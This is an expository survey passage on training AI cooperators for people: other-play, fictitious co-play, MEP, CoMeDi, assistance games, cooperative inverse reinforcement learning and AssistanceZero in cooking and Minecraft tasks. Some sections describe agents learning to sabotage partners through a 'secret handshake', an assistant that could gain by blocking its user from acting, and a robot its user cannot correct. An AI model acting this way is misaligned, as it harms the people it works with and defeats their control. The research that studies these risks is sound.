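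Later researchers tried both ways of training without human data. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues trained an agent with varied artificial partners and reported better results than the 2019 method. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) varied the kitchen instead. Their self-play agent scored higher with people than self-play agents trained on a single layout.

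## Training with many artificial partners, 2020–2026

Recordings of people are slow and expensive to collect, so from 2020 researchers tried training agents with many different artificial partners instead. They hoped that an agent that had practised with enough of them would also work well with a person it had never met, an ability called *zero-shot coordination*. Deciding which differences between partners matter is difficult.

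### Shuffling the labels

*Other-play* changes self-play so that an agent cannot rely on arbitrary conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* explains the idea with a game in which two players who cannot talk each pull one of ten levers. They score only if they pull the same lever. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9.

Self-play settles on one of the nine levers worth 1 point, because an agent always matches a copy of itself. An agent trained separately will probably settle on a different one. The two choose the same lever one time in nine, so they average 0.11 points. If both had picked the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out, they would have scored 0.9 every time.

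Other-play leads agents to that lever by shuffling the labels during training. A *symmetry* is a relabelling of situations and actions that leaves the game's rules and rewards unchanged, such as swapping two of the 1-point levers. In every practice game, the program picks a random symmetry φ and applies it to the partner's policy. The agents then maximise

J_OP = E[ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' policies and E is the average over all the symmetries. A 1-point lever is now worth only 0.11, because the shuffled partner usually pulls a different one. No symmetry moves the 0.9 lever, so it keeps its full value.

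In the card game Hanabi, swapping the card colours does not change the game. Agents trained with one self-play method scored about 24 out of 25 with themselves but only 2.5 in cross-play. Other-play, which shuffles the colours during training, raised the cross-play score to 15.3 and left the self-play score almost unchanged. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent, averaging 15.75 points, and one with a leading self-play agent, averaging 9.15. A November 2026 paper, *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, uses similar shuffling to stop language models from simply agreeing on lever number 1.

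The developer has to supply the symmetries for other-play, and finding them is computationally hard, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. A kitchen may not have any symmetries. Mirroring the ring-shaped corridor swaps clockwise and anticlockwise, but is a symmetry only if the pots and dispensers are also in mirrored positions. Without known symmetries, other-play may be no different from self-play, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*.

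Shuffling the labels also fails to remove some conventions. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a lever game with two rounds, in which the players see each other's first choice. If they match in the first round, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching to the other lever. Both plans work under any relabelling, so other-play does not favour either one, but an agent that repeats will fail to match an agent that switches.

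Other-play also doesn't account for differences in skill. A relabelled copy of an expert cook is as fast and careful as the original, so the agent never practises with a partner who stops to think, forgets the plates or stands in the doorway.

### Keeping the beginners

Strouse and colleagues dealt with both conventions and skill in a method they call *fictitious co-play*. It works as follows:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play. They differ only in the random numbers that set up their neural networks, but because they train separately, they can arrive at different conventions.
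2. Save three versions of each agent: the untrained network, one that earns about half the final reward, and the finished agent. This gives 96 partners, from beginners to experts.
3. Freeze these partners and train a new agent as the best response to the whole set, with a random partner in each game.

A frozen partner never adjusts to the new agent, so the new agent has to do all the adjusting.

Strouse and colleagues' agent did much better when it trained with beginners as well as finished versions. Paired with a human proxy, the agent and its partner delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the agent had trained only with finished versions. With an untrained partner, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0.

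The number of agents made less difference. With the early versions included, starting from only four self-play agents (12 partners in total) gave 8.4 deliveries with the proxy, and going from 32 agents to 128 barely helped. So 12 partners of mixed skill were better training than 32 experts. In this game, at least, practice with unskilled partners seems to matter more than practice with many conventions.

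Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games in the five kitchens. After every two games, they said which of the two partners they preferred. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with the self-play agent, the population agent or an agent trained with a cloned human model (p < .001 for each).

People also preferred it to all three, clearly so against self-play (p < .001) but only just significantly against the human-model agent (p = .047). They preferred the human-model agent to the population agent, although the two did not differ significantly in deliveries, so the number of deliveries did not reflect everything people cared about.

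Obstruction may partly explain these results. One participant wrote that some partners moved around them while others "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way". The fictitious co-play agent moved in 35% of its steps, more than any other agent, which Strouse and colleagues take as a sign of fewer collisions. This evidence is indirect, since an agent that wanders also moves a lot. The fictitious co-play agent also used both pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

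However, the comparison with human data was not very demanding. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games between people in each kitchen, compared with 12 to 17 for Carroll and colleagues, and split those five between the training model and the proxy. Their results show that varied artificial partners can beat a simple model built from a few recordings, but a better model might have done better.

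### Rewarding partners for being different

In fictitious co-play, the variety of conventions depends on chance, so several of the 32 agents may end up with the same one. Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large number of partners. Later methods therefore reward the partners for differing from one another.

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, introduced the method known as MEP. It averages the policies of all n partners,

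π̄(a | s) = (1/n) Σᵢ πᵢ(a | s)

and pays each partner a bonus of −α log π̄(a | s) for taking action a in situation s. The weight α sets how much the bonus counts compared with soup. The bonus is large for actions that the group as a whole rarely takes. On average it equals α times the *entropy* of π̄, which measures how evenly the group spreads its choices.

Suppose two partners stand at a fork. If both always turn left, π̄ gives "left" a probability of 1 and the bonus is zero. If one always turns left and the other always turns right, each choice has a probability of 0.5 and the bonus is 0.69α. The bonus is the same if each partner tosses a coin, so it can't be used to tell partners with different habits from partners with no habits. Zhao and colleagues wanted some randomness, and describe one agent putting an onion down in a random spot.

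MEP also makes the final agent practise more often with partners it scores badly with, because an agent can have a high average score and still do badly with some partners. Suppose one agent scores 95 with nine partners and 0 with the tenth, while another scores 80 with all ten. The first has the higher average, 85.5, but one person in ten might find it useless. The drawback is that MEP's set of partners includes beginners, and the agent may score badly with a beginner even when no agent could score higher. It may then spend much of its practice on partners with whom it has nothing left to learn.

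When paired with the human proxy, MEP scored higher than fictitious co-play in all five kitchens. MEP used 5 agents and fictitious co-play used 10, fewer than the 32 that Strouse and colleagues had used. MEP also had the highest average score with people recruited online, about equal to the score of two people playing together. Zhao and colleagues took the self-play and population scores from the 2019 experiment, which had different participants, and they did not test a human-model agent with people.

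Li and colleagues argue that training toward any fixed goal for the whole group, whether the average score or a measure of how much its members differ, can leave the agent unable to cooperate with some partners. Their method, COLE, repeatedly finds the partners that the current agents handle badly, trains a new agent to work with them and adds it to the group. In a study with 130 people, participants preferred COLE to the other methods on several measures.

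### Partners that sabotage each other

Two partners can act differently, for example by taking different routes to the same pot, and still follow the same convention. Sarkar and colleagues therefore reward a new partner for scoring badly in cross-play with the existing ones.

Rewarding partners directly for low cross-play scores teaches them to sabotage. For example, a cook might put a plate in an odd place at the start of the game. A copy of itself picks the plate up, and they cook normally. Any other partner ignores the plate, and the cook then does nothing for the rest of the game. The cross-play score is very low, but the cook may follow the same convention as everyone else apart from this secret handshake, so practising with it teaches an assistant nothing about people.

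Sarkar and colleagues prevent this with *mixed-play*. For a random length of time, each player's moves come from a random mixture of the new partner and an existing one. Then, without notice, the new partner takes over both sides and earns the ordinary reward for the rest of the game. A missed handshake no longer shows that the game is cross-play, and a cook that gives up after a missed handshake loses reward.

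The full method, CoMeDi, adds one convention at a time. The new convention πₙ minimises

L(πₙ) = −J(πₙ, πₙ) + α J(πₙ, π*) − β J_M(πₙ, π*)

Here π* is the existing convention that works best with πₙ, and J_M is the score in the second part of mixed-play. The weights α and β set how much cross-play and mixed-play count. In the cooking game, α was 0.5 and β was 1. The table uses these weights with invented scores. Its totals are −L, so higher is better.

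| Candidate | Self-play | Cross-play | Mixed-play | Total without mixed-play | Total with mixed-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old convention, new route** | 100 | 95 | 48 | 52.5 | 100.5 |
| **New convention** | 100 | 30 | 45 | 85 | 130 |
| **Saboteur** | 100 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 110 |

Without mixed-play, the saboteur wins. With it, the new convention does.

Sarkar and colleagues observed the same effect in a small game where two players on a beam try to step onto the same space. A player stepped off the beam, which ends the game at a loss, in 16% of cross-play games without mixed-play and in none with it. But when they set the weight β too high, the second convention's moves matched the first one's in 24% of games, so β needs tuning.

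For the cooking game, the researchers generated eight conventions and trained one assistant to imitate all of them while also playing well with itself. Twenty-five people played two 40-second games with each of four assistants in two kitchens. The table shows the average number of dishes served.

| Assistant | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|
| **CoMeDi** | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| **Low cross-play, no mixed-play** | 2.48 | 4.28 |
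| **Partners rewarded for different actions** | 2.24 | 3.36 |
| **Self-play** | 2.08 | 3.68 |

CoMeDi was significantly better than the other three in both kitchens. Its lead was large on the ring, where a wrong guess about direction leads to a collision, and most of that lead came from mixed-play. CoMeDi also beat a skilled human partner, who averaged 3.25 dishes on the ring, but that figure comes from a separate group of only eight people who played in person.

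Participants complained of being blocked by the self-play assistant and by the one trained with different actions. CoMeDi has no memory, so it can break a routine it had settled into with the person. It also sometimes picked up an onion and waited for the person to fetch a plate, and if they didn't, it stood still. Its training partners had all been competent and had always fetched the plate. Fictitious co-play includes beginners among the training partners to prepare an agent for this situation.

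### Generating, reading and imitating partners

A fixed set of partners always has gaps between its members' styles. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) fills them with a method called GAMMA. One neural network compresses a recorded game into a short list of numbers, z, which represents the player's style. Another uses z and the player's moves so far to predict the next move. To create a new partner, the program draws a new z, which may lie between the styles of two recorded players. The assistant trains with a new partner in every game. The recordings can come from artificial players, people or both, and with a little human data, the program can draw z mostly from the region where people's games lie. Liang and colleagues found that GAMMA improved scores with real people whether the recordings came from artificial players or from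 people. However, a style halfway between two real ones may not exist, and a partner halfway between a cook who moves clockwise and one who moves anticlockwise might just hesitate.

An assistant can also adapt to its partner during play. For *CooT*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on games between 36 artificial partners with hidden preferences and the best response to each. It uses the last five games with its current partner to predict what that partner's best response would do next. The network does not change after training, so it adapts only through this record of recent games. Thirty-six people played eight games in a row on the ring with each of four assistants. CooT averaged 63.5 points, compared with 53.0 for MEP, and half the participants chose it as the best partner. Participants rated its adaptation only slightly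 higher than MEP's, at 3.1 against 2.9. CooT starts with an empty record, and with artificial partners it kept improving for about 15 games, so eight games may have been too few to show its full benefit. A household robot that learned this way would also be less helpful to its user during those early games.

Other researchers have returned to human recordings and tried to imitate a wider range of behaviour. In *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026) use an AI model that can interpret images to watch recordings and describe what makes each player's behaviour distinctive. One network learns to produce a coded version of such a description from recent images, and another learns to choose actions that fit it. A developer can also write the description, for example to get a partner that always approaches from the right, but this was tested only on a robot task, with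 a language model judging the results. In Cramped Room, the imitator scored 151.8 with a human proxy, compared with 115.8 for the same kind of network without descriptions. The cooking tests involved no real people. Trivedi and colleagues propose using such imitators in place of people when testing assistants, which would be useful if the descriptions capture how people differ.

### Do the partners resemble people?

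All the methods that do without human data assume that if the partners are varied enough, some of them will behave like the person the assistant eventually meets. Zhao and colleagues prove a version of this. If a person's policy is close to that of some partner in the set, the score with the person is greater than

C · (1 − ε)ᵀ

where C is the assistant's worst score with any partner in the set and T is the number of steps. The number ε limits how far the person's probability for any action may differ, in proportion, from the partner's. Suppose they never differ by more than 1%, which is far closer than any simulated cook is likely to come to a real one. Over a 400-step game, the guarantee is then 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 1.8%, of C. The real score may be much higher, but the proof gives little reason to expect it.

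Sarkar and colleagues give a more useful formula for what a new convention is worth. Suppose the assistant can use whichever of its conventions suits the person best. Adding πₙ then raises its expected score by at least

p(πₙ) · [ J(πₙ, πₙ) − max J(πₙ, π*) ]

where the maximum is over the existing conventions and p(πₙ) is the probability that a person follows the new one. If a convention would gain 80 points but nobody uses it, it adds nothing. One that gains 20 points and suits a quarter of people adds 5. CoMeDi's training looks for a large value in the brackets, which simulation can measure, but it has no estimate of p. Mixed-play removes one kind of partner that no person resembles, the saboteur, and leaves the others in.

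The 25-person study gives some idea of p. Sarkar and colleagues looked at the situations that clearly fitted one of the eight conventions. On the ring, three conventions fitted about 0% of these situations. Twenty of the 25 players mostly followed the self-play convention, and the other five were split between two others, so much of the variety was irrelevant to these players. But in Cramped Room, the self-play convention fitted only 5% of such situations, and most players followed one that CoMeDi had added. Nobody could have known which additions would be useful without testing them with human players.

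These figures can't show whether people did something that none of the eight conventions covers, because those eight were the only options in the analysis. On the ring, more than half of the recorded situations did not clearly fit any of them. The convention may not have mattered in some of these situations, and people may have been doing something new in others.

Training with irrelevant partners often does little harm, which may be why these methods work as well as they do. In the ring-shaped corridor, an assistant that trained with equal numbers of clockwise and anticlockwise partners learns to wait and follow, which takes 11 steps. If 95% of people go clockwise, committing to that direction would take 10.4 steps on average, so the unnecessary variety adds 0.6 steps. An assistant that trained only with clockwise partners commits at once. If people are evenly split, it takes 14 steps on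 average instead of 11, so missing a common habit adds 3 steps, five times as many as preparing for a rare one.

Studies disagree on whether varied artificial partners or human data produce better assistants. Strouse and colleagues found that varied partners did better. Liang and colleagues later compared the two with real players and found that human data did better, especially in a new and more complex kitchen. One likely reason is that a few dozen artificial partners cover only a small part of the strategies possible in a complex kitchen. Another is that Strouse and colleagues had few recordings and used an ordinary cloned model, which tends to blur the differences between players. The human studies of MEP, CoMeDi and CooT don't help settle this, because none of them included an assistant trained with a model of people.

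Human data therefore seems most useful for choosing which artificial partners to practise with, and GAMMA needs only a small amount for this. Human data can also show how people fall short. The people in Strouse and colleagues' study rarely moved, and experts trained by self-play would not have prepared an assistant for that. Untrained networks happened to stand in for such people well enough in a simple cooking game, but a real cook may stop to read a recipe or watch a child, and a random partner does not stop for such reasons.

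Recordings of play are less useful for learning what people want. Strouse and colleagues note that their method needs a known, fixed reward and cannot guarantee that the assistant will respect its partner's preferences or welfare. They suggest using people's stated preferences to adjust or filter assistants before release.

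## Helping people whose goals the assistant does not know, 2014–2025

The cooking agents described so far trained for a known score, such as 20 points for every soup, but people may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* gives an example from a kitchen with onions and tomatoes. Three onions or three tomatoes make a soup worth 20 points, but a mixture is worth nothing. Tomato soup cooks in half the time, but the tomatoes are so far away that making onion soup still earns more points.

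The researchers trained an agent for this kitchen by fictitious co-play. All its practice partners had learned to cook only onion soup, so the agent did too. When a person who disliked onions started a tomato soup, the agent put onions in the same pot and spoiled it. More partners of the same kind would not have helped, because they all trained to earn points, and tomato soup is a poor way to earn them.

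### Practice partners with tastes of their own

The researchers' remedy, *hidden-utility self-play*, gives each practice partner an invented taste. The partner trains alongside a player that earns the ordinary score, but its own reward is

R(s, x, y) = Σₖ wₖ φₖ(s, x, y)

where φₖ records whether event k has just happened, such as someone picking up an onion, and wₖ is the number of points the partner gets for it. The program picks each weight at random from a short list. One partner might gain 10 points for every tomato it puts in a pot and lose 5 for every onion it picks up, so it cooks with tomatoes even though onions would score more. Some partners are stranger, because the lists also allow 10 points for spoiling a soup.

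The program trains 36 of these partners and keeps 18 whose games differ widely in how often each event happens. It adds 18 partners trained with MEP for the ordinary score, and the assistant then practises with both sets. The assistant remembers what its partner has done so far in the game, so it can work out what that partner likes.

The researchers prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward would lead a partner to play that way. The proof allows any reward, but the training covers only weighted sums of events that the researchers listed by hand, so the proof does not guarantee that the training covers every fixed way of playing. The proof also leaves out people who adapt to the assistant.

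The new assistant averaged 277.9 points with a scripted partner that always tried to put tomatoes in the pot, while three assistants trained with score-seeking partners averaged between 15.6 and 23.3.

The researchers also recruited 60 volunteers and assigned 12 to each of five kitchens. They made every assistant wait seven steps before each move, because people in earlier trials disliked partners much faster than themselves. Participants first played freely and ranked the four assistants. They preferred the hidden-utility assistant in every kitchen except the ring. There they ranked MEP higher, even though only the hidden-utility assistant made way for people, according to the researchers' summary of the comments.

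Participants then tried to score as many points as they could. In the tomato kitchen, the hidden-utility assistant correctly added a tomato to a half-made tomato soup 1.41 times on average, while the other three assistants never did. It spoiled a tomato soup with a wrong ingredient 0.21 times on average, roughly half as often as the others (0.37 to 0.41). With people who preferred onions, it scored about as well as the others. Twelve participants are too few to estimate these differences precisely.

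But this assistant still trained for the ordinary score. It learned to follow a tomato cook only because a mixed soup earns nothing. If mixed soups were also worth 20 points, it would have no reason to leave out the onions, however much the person disliked them.

### Making the person's goal the shared reward

An *assistance game* changes what counts as success. The person and the assistant still share a reward, but it depends on a goal θ that only the person knows. The expected joint return becomes

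J(H, A) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, xₜ, yₜ; θ) ]

The average now also includes the goals people might have. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the tomato kitchen, θ could represent which soup the person wants, and r would then give points only for that soup.

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, defined a version in which the person follows a fixed policy π. Once π is fixed, the assistant can treat the person as part of the kitchen, as Carroll and colleagues did in 2019. The difference is that the assistant doesn't know which goal is driving the person's actions. Like Javdani and colleagues' robot, it keeps a belief b(θ) and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action. The 2019 formula for the probability of each next situation s′ therefore gains a sum over goals:

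P(s′ | s, y) = Σ_θ b(θ) Σₓ π(x | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, x, y)

This makes finding the best response a partially observable Markov decision process, the kind of problem that hindsight optimisation simplifies.

For example, suppose an assistant estimates a 60% chance that the cook wants onion soup and a 40% chance of tomato. Adding the right vegetable to the pot saves 5 steps, adding the wrong one wastes 10, and fetching a plate saves 2 steps either way. Adding an onion would waste 1 step on average (0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1), so the assistant fetches the plate, which also gives it time to watch the cook. Meanwhile, the cook picks up a tomato, which cooks who want tomato soup do 90% of the time and cooks who want onion soup do 10% of the time. The chance that the cook wants tomato soup rises to 0.36/0.42, or 86%, and adding a tomato now saves 2.9 steps on average.

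Timing matters in most tasks of this kind. *MindZero* (2026), which tests assistants on a block-building task, notes that help can come too late to be useful, but assistants can also lose a lot by helping early with the wrong goal. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the same kind of planning to assistants that talk with their users, and uses a language model to model the person.

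### When a wrong guess costs nothing

Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best plan is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a predictable effect, so the computing time probably becomes impractical as the problem gets larger. They therefore also studied a simpler case in which the person can ignore unhelpful actions without penalty.

In one game, a player walks through a grid of rooms to fetch wood, food or gold, and has to open a door to enter each room. The assistant may open a door first. If it picks the wrong one, the player opens another, as they would have without help.

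In such games, a simple rule that works well is to offer the help that suits the largest share of the goals still possible. Each time the person turns down an offer, they rule out at least half of the remaining probability. With 16 equally likely goals, the assistant can therefore make at most log₂ 16 = 4 wrong offers. When 12 graduate students played the door game, the assistant cut the number of actions they needed by more than half. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%.

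The guarantee holds only if wrong help is harmless, so it does not cover assistants that get in the user's way. Fern and colleagues point out that this assumption does not fit their own kitchen task, because the user there cannot ignore what the assistant does. For example, the user cannot ignore an onion that the assistant has put in a tomato soup.

When actions are hard to undo, it can help to consider several possible goals at once. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two assistants in a puzzle game with doors, keys and gems. The first picks one goal at random, weighted by how likely it believes each goal to be, and acts on it, which can put another likely goal out of reach. The second chooses the actions that work best on average across all the goals, which keeps both likely goals reachable. But in a puzzle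 where the belief about the goal was wrong, the second assistant failed, while the first sometimes helped by luck.

### When the person can teach

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) lets the person's policy vary as well as the robot's. In the best pair of policies, the person may act slightly inefficiently to inform the robot.

In their example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to the person and a staple 0.49. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips. If the robot initially considers all preferences equally likely and assumes that the person is simply doing what is best for them, it then estimates the value of a paperclip at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the person makes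 one of each instead, they lose 0.02 on their own items, but the robot concludes that they care about both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

Finding the best pair of policies is also hard. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues' *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) exponentially reduced the computation required and removed the requirement that the person be perfectly rational. This allowed them to solve larger problems, in which the simulated person taught and the robot interpreted the person's actions as teaching.

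A robot that does not expect to be taught may be impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with an example in which a person and a robot are building one of two shapes. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person will add one more block, followed by the robot. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

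Suppose the person wants A and the robot gives A a 25% chance. The person puts a block at the side, which is the only correct move for A but one of two correct moves for B, so the robot's estimate for A rises only to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5), or 40%. Because its estimate for B is still higher, the robot puts its own block on top and completes B. If the person had put a block on top, the robot would have put one at the side and also completed B. If the robot starts out giving B more than a two-thirds chance, the person cannot get A.

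Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is to have the robot interpret the move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted B could have made that clear by putting their block on top, so a block at the side must mean A. Each placement is also a correct move for the shape it signals, so signalling takes no extra effort.

This works perfectly if people know the code. Suppose they don't, a quarter of them want A, and the rest want B and pick either of their correct moves at random. The original robot always builds B and is right 75% of the time. The new robot builds A for everyone who wants B but starts at the side, so it is right only 62.5% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that it still gives people more control, because each shape has a move that produces it. That seems right for a regular user who can learn the code, but a first-time user might be better off with the original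 robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method only in simulation.

### Building a house the assistant has never seen

These examples have very few goals, but real tasks can have too many to list. One response is to stop inferring goals and try to keep the user's options open. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps the assistance game and presents a way to handle over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

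Their task uses the building game Minecraft. A person sees a transparent blueprint of a house and builds it block by block with an assistant that cannot see it. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 spots, and each spot holds one of ten block types, including air. The designs come from houses that people built for an earlier study, and the researchers kept the training and test houses separate.

The shared reward is the reduction in the number of actions still needed to finish the house. A correct block earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1. If the assistant is right with probability p, placing a block earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so guessing raises the expected reward only when p is above one half.

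An assistant can do some jobs while knowing little about the person's goal. When the person outlines a building's foundation, for example, the assistant can dig it out without knowing what the roof will look like.

The researchers first tried training the assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that makes actions more likely if good results follow them. They paired the assistant with a simulated builder, which placed or broke an average of 200 blocks when working alone and 203 when working with the assistant. The assistant contributed 0% of the house.

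Laidlaw and colleagues think the score was too noisy to learn from. The score depends partly on what the builder does, and even a sensible guess about the house sometimes loses a point. The clearest signal early in training is that placing and breaking blocks usually loses points, so the assistant learns to do almost nothing. After many adjustments, the best PPO version still contributed only 7.2% of the house.

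### Predicting, then searching

*AssistanceZero* separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It builds on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero is given the rules and the full board position, but the Minecraft assistant isn't given the points a block will earn or the person's next action, so its network has to predict both.

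The network receives the history of the game and produces four outputs: a recommended action for the assistant, an estimate of the future reward, the probability of each block type at every spot in the finished house, and the probability of each possible next action by the person. To choose an action, the program repeats the following search:

1. Pick an action for the assistant, favouring those that have done well in the search so far, that the network recommends or that the search has rarely tried.
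2. Draw an action for the person from the network's prediction and work out the new state.
3. Estimate the points by averaging over the predicted houses.
4. Continue until the search reaches a situation it has not visited before, and use the network's estimate of the future reward from there.
5. Update the average value of each action along the way.

If the network gives a 70% chance that a spot should hold wood and a 30% chance that it should stay empty, placing wood there gains 0.4 points on average. If the person then breaks a wooden block at the same height, the chance of wood might fall to 20%, and placing it would lose 0.6 points on average. The assistant can learn from corrections this way. In one game it built the walls too high, and after the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

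During training, the program has access to the real house, so it can check the prediction for every spot instead of relying on a few noisy points. It also trains the network to recommend the actions the search chose.

With the same simulated builder, *AssistanceZero* contributed 27% of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so extra computing during the game does not explain its lead over PPO. The best PPO assistant had no added goal prediction, which suggests that predicting the house helps mainly when the program also uses the prediction to plan. A version of *AssistanceZero* without memory contributed nothing, as expected if the assistant has to infer the house from the person's earlier actions.

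### Eight models of a builder

All of this depends on how the builder is simulated. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models, using 18 recorded games played by five people. The person built alone in half the games and had help in the other half from an experienced player who couldn't see the blueprint.

Two models learned to build efficiently by reinforcement learning, without any human data. Three learned by behaviour cloning, from the solo games, the assisted games or both. The last three used piKL, a search method that starts from a cloned model's probabilities. It looks for actions that earn more points but stays close to what a person would probably do.

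The table shows each model's average loss in predicting real people's actions, calculated as in Carroll and colleagues' experiment, and how much of the house each model finished alone. Lower losses are better.

| Human model | Loss, people alone | Loss, people with an assistant | Built after 5 min | Built after 10 min | Built after 20 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PPO** | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
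| **AlphaZero** | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| **Cloned, solo games** | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 30% | 58% |
| **Cloned, assisted games** | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 40% | 71% |
| **Cloned, all games** | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| **piKL, solo games** | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 66% | 82% |
| **piKL, assisted games** | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 74% | 92% |
| **piKL, all games** | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
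| **Real people** | – | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The models trained only for reward built much faster than people and predicted their moves badly. A loss of 12.23 means the model typically gave a person's actual move a probability of about 1 in 200,000. With a loss of 1.98, the typical probability is about 1 in 7.

The cloned models predicted single moves best but built too slowly. One small mistake can lead a cloned model into a situation missing from its training recordings, where it makes more mistakes. piKL uses search to recover from these mistakes, but its predictions are slightly worse. Its pace closely matched people's partly because the researchers tuned how strongly it follows the cloned model. It built faster than people when it followed the model less closely, and more slowly when it followed the model more closely.

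The researchers then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with piKL did best overall, and those trained with the two reward-only models did worst. This is probably because an assistant needs to know both what a person's move reveals about the house and how much work the person will do without help. A cloned model is useful for the first, but a reward-only model is useful for neither. However, three of the eight test partners were piKL models, which may have favoured assistants trained with piKL.

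When planning, piKL assumes the other player does nothing. Unlike the person in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the simulated builder therefore does not search for ways to teach the assistant. Any teaching it does has to come from habits in the recordings.

### Sixteen people and three assistants

For the main comparison, the researchers trained the assistant with the piKL model based on all the games. They compared it with two assistants that learned by imitation. One learned to predict a builder's next move from 10,000 simulated games without seeing the blueprint, much as an autocomplete program predicts text. The other started from that network and then learned to copy the experienced human assistant. With the piKL model as the builder, the results were:

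| Assistant | Builder's actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 245 | – |
| **Predicts the builder** | 240 | 2.3% |
| **Copies a human assistant** | 241 | 2.9% |
| **AssistanceZero** | 179 | 26.0% |

*AssistanceZero* saved the simulated builder 66 actions, or 27%, and the pair completed slightly more of the house. The assistant that copied a human had only nine recorded games to learn from, so better data might have helped it, though the researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings to make the best use of those games.

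Sixteen people then took part in a study in which each built the same house five times. The first round was practice. In the other four, whose order varied, they built once alone, once with the copying assistant, once with *AssistanceZero* and once with an expert human player. The researchers told them nothing about the assistants. On a five-point scale, participants rated the helpfulness of *AssistanceZero* at 3.1, the copying assistant at 1.7 and the human expert at 4.0. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with *AssistanceZero* than alone (p < .05 in a one-sided test). Several were impressed that it learned from their corrections.

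The gap between 3.1 and 1.7 is large for such a small study and is good evidence that planning for an unknown goal can work with real people. But the action count includes only placing and breaking blocks. It would not include any time a participant spent waiting for the assistant or walking around it, which only the rating might reflect.

### Paying the assistant only for its own work

While trying to make PPO work, Laidlaw and colleagues also changed the reward to count only the blocks the assistant placed or broke itself. This removed the noise that the builder's actions added to the reward and got the assistant to do a little more. But they warn that training with this reward no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain if it prevents the person from acting and does the work itself.

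Suppose ten blocks are left, and the person and the assistant can each place one per step. Together they finish in five steps. If the assistant stands in the doorway so that the person can't reach the wall, it needs ten steps to place all the blocks. With a discount of 0.95 per step, the value the researchers used, the totals are:

| | Shared reward | Reward for the assistant's own blocks |
|---|---|---|
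| **Work together** | 9.05 | 4.52 |
| **Block the person** | 8.03 | 8.03 |

Blocking the person loses a point under the shared reward, but under the other reward it earns the assistant almost twice as much, even though the house takes twice as long to build. Laidlaw and colleagues describe this as a risk, not as something they saw their assistants do.

The shared reward protects the person only while their actions bring the house closer to completion. If someone places more wrong blocks than right ones, their moves lose points on average, and an assistant with this reward could gain by keeping them away from the wall. A parent building a house with a small child would not want the assistant to do this, but the reward depends only on the blocks.

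## Assistants that preserve the user's options at a bystander's expense, 2020–2026

Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant had to work out which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ houses the person wanted. Other researchers avoid guessing goals and instead train assistants to expand what people can do. Clearing a blocked doorway, for example, helps with any goal on the other side. The usual measure of what someone can do is *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. But an assistant may reduce other people's options while increasing its user's.

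### Counting options in bits

Empowerment is the mutual information between a person's actions and the state they reach:

I(X; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | X)

X is the action and S′ is the state that follows. H(S′) is the entropy of that state, meaning how uncertain an observer is about where the person will end up. H(S′ | X) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the action. The difference measures how much the action determines the state that follows. One bit corresponds to a choice between two equally likely states.

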